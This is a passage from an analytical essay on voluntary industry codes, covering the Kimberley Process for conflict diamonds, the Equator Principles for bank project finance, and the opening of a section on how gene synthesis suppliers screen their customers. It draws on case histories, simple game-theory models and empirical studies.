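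Shoppers can't tell whether a diamond's sale funded a war, so a boycott would have hurt every seller. De Beers had the most to lose because around 2000 it sold roughly two-thirds of the world's rough diamonds, down from about 80% in the 1980s, and paid for much of the advertising for diamonds in general. World production of rough diamonds was worth about $10 billion a year, so a boycott that cut demand by a tenth would have cost De Beers more than $600 million in annual sales, while a dealer with a thousandth of the market would have lost $1 million. Dow and DuPont were in a similar position in the chemical industry.

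Certification was also fairly cheap for De Beers, because most of its stones came from large industrial mines in southern Africa, whose output is easy to document. Rebels mostly sold alluvial diamonds, which individual diggers sift out of riverbeds. But De Beers had long bought stones on the open market to support prices, and Global Witness accused it of buying UNITA's. De Beers stopped buying on the open market in Angola in 1999. Other dealers could still buy UNITA's stones, so De Beers had good reason to want a rule that applied to everyone.

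South Africa, Botswana and Namibia, which all mine diamonds, called the first meeting. The industry set up the World Diamond Council that July to represent it in the talks.

### How a parcel of diamonds gets its certificate

An exporter takes diamonds to a government office, which verifies their source, packs them in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate, as the Responsible Jewellery Council's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme and WDC SoW* explains. The certificate lists the exporter, the importer, the weight and the value in dollars. If all the diamonds come from one country, it also names the country. The importing country's officials compare the parcel with the certificate and send the exporting office a confirmation.

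Both governments also report their trade figures. If one country reports sending 100,000 carats worth $10 million to another, the second country's import figures should match. A mismatch can expose a parcel that somebody altered on the way, but this check doesn't help if the exporting office was wrong about where the stones came from. Each government is supposed to have internal controls that trace diamonds back to the mine. That is hard where thousands of people dig along a river, and a false origin is as much of a problem here as it is for tagged coltan.

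Participants check each other through annual reports and review visits. A visiting team usually has members from three governments, one from industry and one from a campaign group. The plan was to visit each participant about once every three years, but the scheme's rules allow a visit only if the country agrees (Kimberley Process, 2017). Some countries have gone 10 to 15 years without a visit, according to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025). In 2026 the monitoring group finalised six review reports. At that pace, each of the 60 participants would be reviewed once every ten years.

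Government certification ends once a stone is cut or polished. After that, the trade relies on its own System of Warranties, in which each seller puts a guarantee on the invoice. Sellers can base this guarantee on personal knowledge or on a written guarantee from their own supplier, according to *Kimberley Process appeasement in the diamond trade*, a sceptical article on a gem-trade website. A jeweller at the end of the chain may therefore rely on a series of promises that nobody has checked. The founding rules provided for independent auditors and penalties set by the industry. But the scheme doesn't require companies to undergo independent audits or publish results, according to *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, a critique by the Belgian research institute IPIS and several campaign groups.

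### The ban on trade with outsiders

The United Nations had already tried certificates for single countries. In 1998 the Security Council banned trade in Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate, and two years later it did the same for Sierra Leone. Rebels simply smuggled their stones into neighbouring countries that required no certificate, as Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) explain in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*

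The Kimberley Process closes this gap by barring participants from trading rough diamonds with non-participants. Unlike a chemical firm outside Responsible Care, a country that stays out loses most of its legal buyers. It can't legally sell to India, which cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). It also can't sell to Belgium, Israel or the United Arab Emirates, where much of the trading takes place. All the major African exporters joined at the start.

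Such a ban would normally break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, under which a government can't refuse goods from one member that it accepts from another. The WTO therefore approved a waiver in 2003, which covers the scheme's participants and any other WTO member that announces it wants to take part, according to the jewellery trade magazine JCK. The EU cites this waiver to justify its own restrictions in *European Union #229 (v.4)*, an entry in a WTO database of trade measures. The waiver is temporary, and a request to extend it was on the agenda of a WTO meeting in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

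The ban also makes expulsion a much heavier punishment. In the invented example of three suppliers, each earned 93 a year by keeping the code and 112 by secretly breaking it. Suppose the other two expel the cheat and keep the code going, rather than abandoning it, and the cheat is left with no income. The threshold for d^k then falls from 19/24 to 19/112, or about 0.17. At d = 0.9, the code could survive 16 years of undetected cheating, up from two. If the expelled supplier could still earn 50 a year by smuggling, the code could survive 11 years.

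These figures assume that the others always expel a cheat once they catch it. If they do so only with probability p, and otherwise let it carry on, the condition becomes p × d^k ≥ 0.17 when expulsion leaves the cheat with nothing. The chance of expulsion then has to be at least 23% if cheating takes three years to detect, and about 49% if it takes ten.

### Who gets expelled

The clearest success is the Republic of Congo (Congo-Brazzaville), the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2004 a review mission found that it was exporting far more diamonds than it mined or legally imported, and the other participants dropped it from the list. It had to meet several conditions before returning in November 2007. Lebanon lost its place around the same time because it hadn't passed the necessary law, but it did so in 2005 and was readmitted. Both cases suggest that governments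 thought access to the market was worth some effort.

Milder measures also worked in some cases. In 2007, after evidence emerged that diamonds from rebel-held Côte d'Ivoire were reaching the market through Ghana, the scheme had an independent expert inspect every Ghanaian shipment before export. Ghana kept its membership, and the inspections ended in 2011.

Venezuela was harder to deal with. A campaign group reported major violations in 2006, and two years later the country "separated" itself from the scheme, promising not to trade rough diamonds until it had credible controls. It kept reporting zero exports, but mining continued, and smugglers probably took most of the stones to Guyana and Brazil. Both countries are participants and could certify the stones as their own. The other participants never agreed to expel Venezuela, and expulsion would not have closed the smuggling route.

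Zimbabwe was the most serious test. Prospectors found a large deposit at Marange in 2006, and tens of thousands of diggers arrived. The authorities took the area by force in 2008, and at least 200 diggers died. A review mission recommended suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months, but in 2009 the participants agreed on a joint plan to bring it back into compliance. Talks on approving its exports ended in stalemate in June 2010, and Zimbabwe threatened to sell the diamonds anyway, according to Omar (2010) in *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval*. The 2011 chair, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, allowed the exports that March. Rukuni (2011) reports in *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* that the United States objected and threatened anyone who bought the diamonds, because a state company under American sanctions was a partner in the mines. In November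 2011 the participants lifted the remaining restrictions.

Zimbabwe had many diamonds to sell, so its threat to leave was credible. Millions of carats outside the scheme would also have tempted cutters and dealers to go around it. Congo-Brazzaville had no such leverage. This difference fits the pattern of the other cases, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the killings at Marange also fell outside the scheme's definition of a conflict diamond.

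The definition clearly applied in the Central African Republic, where rebels overthrew the government in March 2013. The scheme suspended the country that May. It later allowed exports from approved zones, and in 2019 it loosened the monitoring there, according to IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019). It lifted the ban completely in November 2024.

Many diamonds got past that embargo. According to IPIS, participants intercepted only a handful of shipments from the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire, while hundreds of thousands of carats from the two countries reached the market. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition argues that embargoes without strong supporting measures encourage smuggling and violence. A trade ban can stop a government from selling openly, but it does much less to stop smugglers, who can carry diamonds worth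 a year's income across a border in a pocket.

### Did certification reduce the fighting?

Conflict diamonds fell from as much as 15% of the world's rough diamonds in the mid and late 1990s to less than 1% by 2015, according to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition. Their value fell from at most $1.5 billion a year to under $140 million. The industry put the earlier share at about 4%. All these figures are imprecise because nobody can count smuggled stones directly.

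They are also weak evidence of what the scheme achieved. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the scheme officially started. Once a rebel war ends, diamonds from the same riverbed no longer count as conflict diamonds, even if nothing else about the mining has changed. Sierra Leone's official exports rose from $1 million in 1999 to $141 million in 2007, but peace alone would have brought much of that trade into official channels.

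Binzel, Fehr and Link tried to separate the scheme's effect from these other changes. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares about 55 kilometres across and used geology and river maps to find 689 where alluvial diamonds were likely. They avoided data on actual mines because fighting affects where people dig. They then compared how often battles took place in those 689 squares and in the rest from 1997 to 2013.

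Before the scheme, 8.6% of the diamond squares saw at least one battle in an average year. Between 2002 and 2005 this share fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the other squares, so fighting there more than halved. The relative fall grew to between 6.5 and 7.2 points in later years, partly because fighting increased in the other squares. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2002.

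About half of the early effect came from Angola and Sierra Leone. Without those two countries, the estimate for 2002 to 2005 is only weakly significant, though Binzel and colleagues still found reductions of 4.0 and 4.5 points in the two later periods. When they compared squares within the same country and year, the early reduction was 4.5 points. They found no similar change in areas suitable for alluvial gold mining, which makes it less likely that small-scale mining areas in general were becoming calmer. This finding also suggests that armed groups didn't move from diamonds to gold on a large scale, whereas armed groups in eastern Congo do seem to have moved into gold after the American law on conflict minerals.

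The timing is still a problem. The study treats 2002 as the scheme's first year because governments had agreed to start issuing certificates early, but the two wars also ended that year. Comparing squares within Angola only partly solves this. If UNITA fought mainly around the diamond fields that paid for its army, peace would have reduced violence in those squares more than in others, even without certificates.

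The study also doesn't compare members with non-members. Joining was voluntary, and nearly all the big African producers joined immediately, which left no good comparison group. For the same reason, it can't separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the certificates, or from everything else that campaigners and the United Nations were doing. An earlier country-level study also found less conflict after certification. Another found no substantial effect, but it looked mainly at industrial mines. On balance, the scheme probably did reduce fighting, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

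### Why the standard barely changed

The rules define conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The definition therefore excludes diamonds from a field where soldiers shoot diggers and diamonds that pay for one state's invasion of another. Only two situations, in Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, have ever officially met it.

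Changing the definition requires consensus, so any one participant can block it. If each of 60 participants had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass 55% of the time (0.99^60). Objections are far more likely than that when a proposal concerns the conduct of armies and police. The veto probably helped to recruit members, because no government had to fear that others would later impose stricter rules on it. But it also lets a member under suspicion vote on its own case.

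A reform cycle that ended in 2019 failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. Another lasted three years and also failed, at the scheme's annual plenary in Dubai in November 2025. African governments had backed a text that added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state groups. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by states, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). African delegations in particular saw any mention of state violence as a threat to their sovereignty. 2025 was the third year in a row without agreement (*Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform*, 2025).

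The chair of the meeting said that 30 countries had endorsed the text and blamed a "very small minority" for blocking it. The World Diamond Council made a similar argument. Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025) reports that the campaign groups disagreed, saying that vetoes "came from all sides". The votes on this text support the chair's account, but a text that included state violence would have failed too. The narrowest definition therefore stayed in place, even though some governments wanted a wider one.

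The participants couldn't agree on a chair for 2026 either. Israel had blocked Qatar, Zimbabwe withdrew its offer at the last minute, and South Africa objected to another year under the United Arab Emirates. Cost was also an obstacle, because the chair has to host two international meetings. The United States didn't attend, even online. India eventually won unanimous approval in a written vote just before Christmas, JCK (2026) reported.

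India's year as chair didn't break the deadlock over the definition of conflict diamonds. When the New Delhi plenary opened on 30 November 2026, the World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for "a decision on two words". IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the meeting ended on 4 December without one. The council now wants Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the question. Although the need for consensus blocked any change to the scheme's purpose, the participants did agree on administrative matters: how to fund the secretariat until 2029, its 2027 budget, what to do if there is no vice-chair, and Armenia as chair for 2028.

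### Russian diamonds

Russia mines around a third of the world's diamonds, according to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU and its allies have argued that these diamonds help pay for the war. They still count as conflict-free and get certificates, because the definition of conflict diamonds covers only those that fund rebels. Russia used the consensus rule to stop the 2024 plenary from discussing the matter, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024).

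The EU therefore acted outside the scheme and banned Russian diamonds in coordination with the other G7 countries, as EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024) explains. Its ban on direct imports took effect in January 2024. From that March, the ban also covered larger Russian stones cut and polished in a third country.

Kimberley certificates are of limited use in enforcing the second part. They cover only rough stones, and a trading hub can issue a "mixed origin" certificate that doesn't name the countries the stones came from. Buyers therefore need separate evidence of origin. Participants that haven't joined the sanctions also still treat Russia as a member in good standing and can legally buy its diamonds.

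Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition of conflict diamonds in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. On this view, the African text had no chance in Dubai, whatever its merits for people in mining areas.

### The groups that left, and the case for staying

The two organisations whose reports had launched the campaign both left the scheme. Global Witness left in December 2011, weeks after the decision on Marange, and also complained about the scheme's failures in Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela. Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, left in December 2017.

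IMPACT also signed IPIS's critique, which argues that the scheme now does more to hide problems than to solve them. Governments want their certificates to be believed, so they have little reason to report weaknesses. Sellers use the certificate as a general ethical label, even though it covers only one kind of violence. The critics prefer the kind of company due diligence that the OECD recommends, with independent audits and published results. That would put some of the burden on the firms that profit from the trade. But the smelter audits already work roughly this way, and smelters that had probably processed ore from Rubaya passed them.

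Defenders of the scheme see its narrow scope as what keeps so many countries in it. The World Diamond Council calls the scheme indispensable, and the Council's then president, Feriel Zerouki, said the scheme could not judge state actions because it is "not a political or a security body", according to Darren Parker's *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (2025). A stricter scheme might lose Russia and several African producers. The trade ban would then be much weaker, since those countries could supply one another's buyers, and rebels might again find a legal market in a neighbouring country.

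This is a strong argument against expelling large producers, but a weaker one against setting higher standards. The G7 countries added their own rule for Russian diamonds without leaving the scheme, and its certificates and ban on trade with non-members stayed in place. Companies could also require audits of their suppliers on top of the government certificate. A stricter group like this would have less reach, because it could refuse only diamonds its own members would have bought, but it wouldn't need Russia's consent.

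## The Equator Principles: banks that set common conditions for borrowers

Banks that finance dams, mines and pipelines also have a joint code, which covers their customers rather than their sources. A bank that signs the Equator Principles agrees not to finance a large project unless the borrower meets common environmental and social conditions. Unlike the Kimberley Process, the code has no governments enforcing it. Ten banks announced it on 4 June 2003, and by June 2026 it had 126 signatories, according to *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) by BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors what banks finance.

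### One project, several lenders

In project finance, banks lend to a company that exists only to build and run one project, such as a power station. They rely on the project's income, such as electricity sales, for repayment and usually have no claim on the firms that own the company. If protesters or a court stop construction, the project may never earn the income to repay the loan.

*The Equator Principles* (Weber and Acheta, 2016) reports that the average project raised $365 million in 2012. Few banks want to carry that much risk alone, so banks form a syndicate, in which each provides part of the loan. One or more lead arrangers examine the borrower, negotiate the terms and monitor the project afterwards, while the other banks mostly just supply money.

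### Why ten banks wanted the same rules

Campaign groups began targeting private banks in the late 1990s. Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019) recount in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* that after the World Bank withdrew from China's Three Gorges Dam, the project went ahead with financing from large private banks, which then became targets themselves.

Some banks had much more to fear from campaigners than others. *The Equator Principles* (Amalric, 2005) defines a bank's reputation risk as the chance of a campaign multiplied by what the campaign would cost the bank. Both are high for a bank with a famous name, millions of personal customers and many active campaign groups in its home country. A little-known specialist lender can finance a controversial dam with little risk to its reputation.

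The exposed banks therefore had to set stricter conditions and lost business to rivals that didn't, which is the lone screener's problem again. Amalric suggests that they created the principles to make those rivals follow the same rules. The founders mostly fit this explanation. Nine of the ten had large retail businesses, and five mentioned the value of a common industry standard when they signed. None of the 15 banks that joined over the following year mentioned it. They talked about social responsibility instead.

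But most of those later members were also large retail banks, so the founders' profile is only weak evidence. Amalric offers two other explanations, that the principles help banks spot risky projects and that they help the industry answer critics of large projects, and all three could be true at once.

### From application to loan contract

The arranging banks first place a project in one of three categories. Category A projects could cause serious harm that is varied, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B projects could cause harm that is limited to the site and mostly reversible, and category C projects could cause little or no harm. A dam that would flood several villages would almost certainly be in category A. If several banks arrange the loan, they have to agree on the category.

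For projects in categories A and B, the borrower must then assess the environmental and social risks. In 35 rich countries that the banks count as well regulated, they mainly check that the project complies with local law. Elsewhere, they apply the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies. A country counts as well regulated if it belongs to the OECD and the World Bank classes it as high-income, according to the Equator Principles website, so the banks don't judge each country's laws themselves.

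For riskier projects, the borrower also writes a plan for managing the risks, consults people living nearby and reports on its progress. An independent expert reviews the assessment and the plan. The lenders share part of the vetting because they can all use these documents, but each bank still decides whether the documents are good enough. Buyers share more of the vetting with smelter audits, because they can all use one auditor's result.

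The borrower's promises then go into the loan contract as covenants, conditions it must meet for the life of the loan. If it breaks one, the banks are supposed to work with it to fix the problem. They can ultimately treat a serious breach as a default and demand their money back. But an unfinished dam earns nothing, so lenders that pull out during construction would probably lose heavily. They therefore have the most bargaining power before they pay out the loan.

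Borrowers bear most of the cost, because they prepare the documents and carry out the plan. Amalric expected the most expensive part for banks to be turning down profitable deals. Contreras and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the checks themselves cost a very small fraction of the fee a bank earns for advising on a project.

The code has also grown to cover more kinds of loan:

| Version | Main changes |
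|---|---|
| 2003 | Covered project finance for projects costing $50 million or more |
| 2006 | Lowered the threshold to $10 million, added advice on project finance, and required a way for local people to complain |
| 2013 | Added some corporate loans for projects and some short-term bridge loans, and required estimates of greenhouse gas emissions |
| 2020 | Added some refinancing and acquisitions, climate and human-rights assessments, and more requirements in rich countries |

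The rules for corporate loans still leave a gap, because they apply only if the whole loan and the bank's own commitment are each at least $50 million. If five banks each commit $40 million to a $200 million corporate loan, none of them has to apply the principles, although they would have to for a $10 million project-finance deal.

### How shared loans spread the code

The ten founding banks had about 30% of the market for syndicated project loans. A year later the code had 25 members with about 75% of the market. Amalric says the code spread because a borrower has to satisfy every bank in the syndicate. An arranger that ignored the principles risked having too few banks join the loan. The law firm Norton Rose gave clients the same warning in June 2003 and suggested that arrangers outside the code might want to apply it anyway.

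Suppose a borrower needs five lenders and picks them at random, in proportion to their market share. If the code's members hold 30% of the market, 83% of syndicates would include at least one member (1 − 0.7^5). At 75%, nearly all of them would. Real borrowers don't choose at random, and one that wants to avoid the conditions can look for five banks outside the code, though these get harder to find as more banks join.

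Shared loans also make cheating less profitable. In the invented example of three suppliers, a secret cheat won all the unsafe buyers, worth 18 a year. If every sale to an unsafe buyer instead needs two suppliers, a lone cheat gains only the 1 it saves on vetting, and earns 94. The threshold for d^k falls from 19/24 to (94 − 93) / (94 − 88) = 1/6, or about 0.17. At d = 0.9, the code could survive 17 years of undetected cheating, up from two. This protection disappears if two members cheat together, or if one finds a partner outside the code.

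Members press the banks they work with to join, partly to avoid doing the extra checks alone. They also tend to lend with other members, and each new member gives them another partner that already follows the same rules.

Contreras and colleagues tested whether this pressure works, using 18,729 collaborations between banks that arranged project loans from 2003 to 2014. For each member and non-member, they calculated the share of the member's project loans over the previous five years that the two had arranged together. A member that arranges 40% of its loans with one outsider has a much stronger reason to want that outsider to join than a member that arranges only 1% with it.

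They then used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers often use to study survival. It estimates how each factor changes a bank's chance of joining in a given year, and allows for banks that never join:

chance of joining = baseline × exp(b₁ × peer pressure + b₂ × ties to members + b₃ × public campaigns + controls)

Banks under the most peer pressure were 33% more likely to join than those under the least. If a bank under little pressure had a 3% chance of joining in some year, a similar bank under the most pressure would have a 4% chance. This effect is modest and probably can't explain the whole jump from 10 members to 25 in the first year.

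Banks that already worked with members were also more likely to join, regardless of how much those members depended on them. For example, China Development Bank began holding briefings on the principles after it started working more with Barclays. But banks that did a larger share of their business with members were no more likely to join than those that did a smaller share.

Public campaigns helped too. A bank was more likely to join after BankTrack had listed one of its loans as a "dodgy deal", although the largest banks were less affected. That doesn't fit easily with Amalric's idea that the most exposed banks joined first. But many of the most exposed banks had joined in the first year, and the large banks still outside may have been the ones that cared least about campaigns.

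Banks don't choose their partners at random, so part of the estimated peer effect may come from similar banks making similar decisions. The study adjusts for region, size and profits, but it can't rule this out completely.

By 2012, 20 of the 25 largest arrangers of project loans were members, according to Weber and Acheta. The other five were all Asian: State Bank of India (ranked second worldwide), two other Indian banks, Korea Development Bank and Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation. A few large non-member banks from one country can probably finance a project there without any member's help, so syndication gives the code less influence in a market like India's.

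### What happens to a bank that ignores the rules

The Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022) barred members from providing project finance to a client that was unwilling or unable to comply with the Principles. But the association could remove a member only for failing to report or pay its fee. It had no authority to deal with complaints about how a bank handled a particular project. Members also gave up the right to sue each other over their conduct as members, except for fraud.

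Under the procedure introduced in 2010, a bank that didn't report first got a written reminder. The association named it publicly after three months and removed it after another three, according to 3BL Media. The bank could then rejoin by adopting the principles again. BankTrack called the two grounds for removal disappointing and wanted the association to look at how banks applied the principles in actual deals.

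A new company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced the association in January 2024, and the current rules are somewhat tougher. New members spend about 18 months on probation and must undergo an independent review before becoming full members, according to Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory*. Full members must have a review at least every three years and publish a summary. The reviewers check a sample of deals to see whether the bank's procedures meet the requirements.

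The Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page states that the central office doesn't verify members' reports or whether they apply the principles. The office would struggle to do so with its small staff and budget. According to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*, its secretariat has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff and each member pays £7,500 in 2026, which comes to less than £1 million a year from 126 members.

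If a review finds that a bank's checks are poor, the bank faces no clear penalty beyond embarrassment, as with Responsible Care's outside audits. The bank's lending partners may be stricter, because they share the losses if a project fails.

Under guidance on the Equator Principles website, members must also make their own decisions, keep competitively sensitive information to themselves and never propose a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. A borrower rejected by one member can therefore approach others, and one of them may judge the same project more favorably.

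### Better loan terms for vetted borrowers

Banks would find it easier to keep vetting borrowers if vetting paid for itself. *Banking on the equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) compared banks that adopted the principles with banks that didn't, and examined how share prices moved when banks announced that they were joining. The adopters were significantly larger and had different social and environmental policies, but were otherwise mostly similar. Shareholders did not react negatively to the announcements. They may have expected the benefits to cover the costs, or expected little to change.

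*The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, a more recent paper by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, studied commercial loans from 2001 to 2007. The four largest US banks joined the code at different times: Citi in June 2003, Bank of America in April 2004, Wells Fargo in July 2005 and JPMorgan in December 2006. The study compared the change in each bank's loans after it joined with the change at banks that joined later or never joined.

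Borrowers from the new members paid significantly lower spreads (the interest charged above a benchmark rate). Their contracts also contained more environmental covenants, including duties to report problems, pay for audits and clean up pollution. Loans with these covenants were more likely to end early or be renegotiated, which suggests that the banks enforced the covenants. The borrowers' environmental performance improved afterwards, and their estimated cost of raising money from shareholders fell.

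A lower spread saves the borrower money but, by itself, reduces the bank's income. Amiram and colleagues argue that covenants make a loan safer, and that competition forces banks to pass on some of the savings. This fits their finding that spreads fell more in competitive markets and at banks with more experience of project finance.

The fall in spreads remained when the study compared the same borrower over time, and when it included only firms that used the same bank before and after that bank joined. This makes it less likely that the fall came from cleaner companies moving to these banks, which would be the reverse of the adverse selection in Responsible Care. But only four banks joined, so any other change at one of them around the same time could affect the results. The study also covers ordinary commercial loans, most of which fall outside the principles, so it is better evidence that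 the code changed how these banks lend in general than that it improved dams or pipelines.

Power and Tandja-M. (2025), in *Does it pay to be Green?*, studied international data on project loans themselves and also found lower spreads for borrowers that dealt with member banks. These borrowers attracted more lenders and more support from multilateral development banks (public lenders such as the World Bank).

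Power and Tandja-M. then estimated that if a new policy encouraged more firms to use member banks, the firms that switched only because of the policy would not get lower spreads. Borrowers therefore seem to get part of the discount for volunteering, since a firm that seeks out a stricter lender shows that it expects to pass the checks. If every bank applied the same conditions, a borrower could no longer show this by its choice of lender, though the covenants might still make its loan safer. A joint code may therefore lose some of its financial benefit as it spreads.

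### Did the projects themselves improve?

There is much less evidence about the dams, mines and pipelines. According to Contreras and colleagues, no study as of 2019 had shown whether, or how much, the principles had advanced sustainable development. Weber and Acheta interviewed project financiers and others involved, and read members' reports. They concluded that banks joined mainly for their reputation and to manage risk, and that the code had not significantly changed the banks. They called for minimum standards for every project and a way to enforce them.

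It is also unclear how many rejected projects found money elsewhere. Amalric notes that in 2004 BankTrack passed on a rumour that some banks outside the code were advertising their lack of standards to attract less scrupulous clients. This is weak evidence, but members' reports can't settle the question either. They cover only deals that closed, so they don't show whether a refused borrower improved the project, gave up or went to another lender.

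In 2020 BankTrack examined 37 projects that members had financed in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. The principles require borrowers to consult local people and give them a way to complain. In 24 of the projects, BankTrack couldn't find evidence of one or both of these, and in 16 of those 24 it found evidence of neither. Some of these procedures may exist without any public record, but if researchers can't find a complaints system, local people probably can't use it either.

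BankTrack has also published detailed reports on four projects that it says broke the code's minimum standards, including the East African Crude Oil Pipeline in Uganda and Tanzania. Outsiders struggle to check many other projects because banks need a client's consent to publish a project's name, and clients often don't give it. The Governance Rules note that most members are commercial banks with a duty of confidentiality. That duty is a reasonable defence of keeping financial details private, but it seems a weaker reason to keep the existence of a large dam secret.

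In 2019 BankTrack and dozens of other groups asked for a central body to hear complaints. The association promised to consider it, but its chair later said it wouldn't happen. The association says each bank is responsible for its own projects. BankTrack complained to a United Nations working group on human rights in April 2023. The code's steering committee answered the working group's letter in July 2024 and was still waiting for a response at the end of September, according to Equator Principles (2024).

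Campaigners have had more success in changing the rules. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer, in *The structuration of issue-based fields*, followed the code from 2003 to 2008 and found that pressure from campaign groups led banks to report more about how they assess risk, but that the banks kept enough control to shape the rules largely to their liking. A later campaign over members' financing of the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States helped bring about the 2020 version, which increased the requirements in rich countries but didn't meet campaigners' demand to end lending for new fossil-fuel projects.

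### Why the largest American banks left

In early March 2024, the Equator Principles website showed that JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were no longer members. Citi had been a founding member. Climate-finance alliances were also losing members, and some Republican politicians had been suggesting that membership of environmental groups could breach antitrust law. None of the four banks gave this as its reason for leaving, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024).

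Citi and Wells Fargo pointed to the code's restructuring that January. JPMorgan said it now had its own experts and procedures and didn't need to be a member. Bank of America stressed that it could make independent decisions about clients. All four said they would continue to use the principles to inform their lending. A campaigner at the environmental group Stand.earth replied that they were abandoning "a bare minimum set of standards" that banks had written themselves.

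The restructuring was probably a real reason for banks to leave. The Dutch development bank FMO, which had little to fear from American politicians, also cited the legal changes when it left on 2 January 2024. FMO (2024) added that European and national rules increasingly covered the same issues. But restructuring alone doesn't explain why the four largest US banks all left within a few months while most European members stayed, so political pressure very likely contributed.

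The Nordic bank Nordea left the Equator Principles in April 2026 after 18 years, saying it had built environmental and social checks into its own risk management. A code can lose members because they have learned from it what to do. Outsiders then have even less information about whether those banks keep doing it.

Membership was 126 in June 2026, down from a peak of 138. New members, many from Asia, partly offset the loss, according to IAIA's *The Main Thing Is to Keep the Main Thing*. Germany's Commerzbank and Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung joined in 2025, and the Swedish export credit agency EKN joined in September 2026 (Equator Principles, 2026). Members closed 25% more deals covered by the code in 2024 than in 2023 (Equator Principles, 2025), though a good year for infrastructure lending could explain the increase.

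A bank that leaves the code loses far less than a diamond exporter that leaves the Kimberley Process, because the code's members can still lend alongside non-members. But an American bank that wants to share a loan with a French or Japanese member will still have to accept that member's conditions for the project. The departures are likely to matter most where American banks can provide the whole loan among themselves.

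## Gene synthesis: competing suppliers that screen their customers

Banks press one another to follow the Equator Principles because they share loans, whereas a laboratory that orders synthetic DNA needs only one supplier, so a buyer that one company refuses can try the next. The laboratory sends a sequence, the string of letters that spells out a gene, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, but somebody could also use it to make a toxin or a dangerous virus. In 2009 five large suppliers therefore founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to check both the order and the customer.

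### The standards war of 2009

In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. Seven companies formed a first consortium that summer to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2004 law had made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the strain used as a vaccine. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

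Five German firms had meanwhile started their own association and drafted a code under which human experts reviewed the matches that software found, which was thorough but expensive. In mid-2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper but less comprehensive method, in which software alone would compare orders with a list of worrying sequences. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already did better, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the plan. In November they founded the IGSC with three other firms, and its protocol closely resembled the German code, including the review by human experts.

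The more expensive standard won, although price competition alone would have favoured the cheaper one. The founders were trying to avoid a loss they would all share, as the chemical industry was after Bhopal. In the launch statement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the head of GeneArt said the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record".

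### Judging what a customer intends

Members compare the full sequence of every order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public databank. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert accepts the order, rejects it or asks more about the customer. Members keep records for at least eight years. They "reserve the right" to refuse an order and notify the authorities, which is weaker than a duty to do so.

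Customers give their institution, address and contact details, and the supplier checks their names against government lists. Anyone who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen also has to explain what it is for. Members supply such DNA only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. Under the 2024 version of the protocol, they don't sell it to resellers unless the resellers identify the end users.

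A DNA supplier has to judge what a customer intends to do, while a smelter's auditor or a diamond official asks where something came from, a question with a factual answer even if the papers are false. The protocol advises members to consider whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent, so the supplier needs staff who understand the research well enough to notice a bad answer. If it refuses the order, it also loses the sale.

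Reporting a customer is even harder. Epstein and colleagues note that suppliers depend on their customers' trust and have to protect customers' intellectual property, since an order may reveal an unpublished design. A supplier that reports an honest researcher to the police may lose that researcher's business for good.

### What screening costs

The cost of screening one order does not seem to be public. Much of it is expert time, because software can compare sequences cheaply but a person has to investigate the matches. If the software flags one order in 50, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends an hour on each, expert review adds an average of $2 per order. That is 0.4% of the price of a $500 order but 4% of a $50 one.

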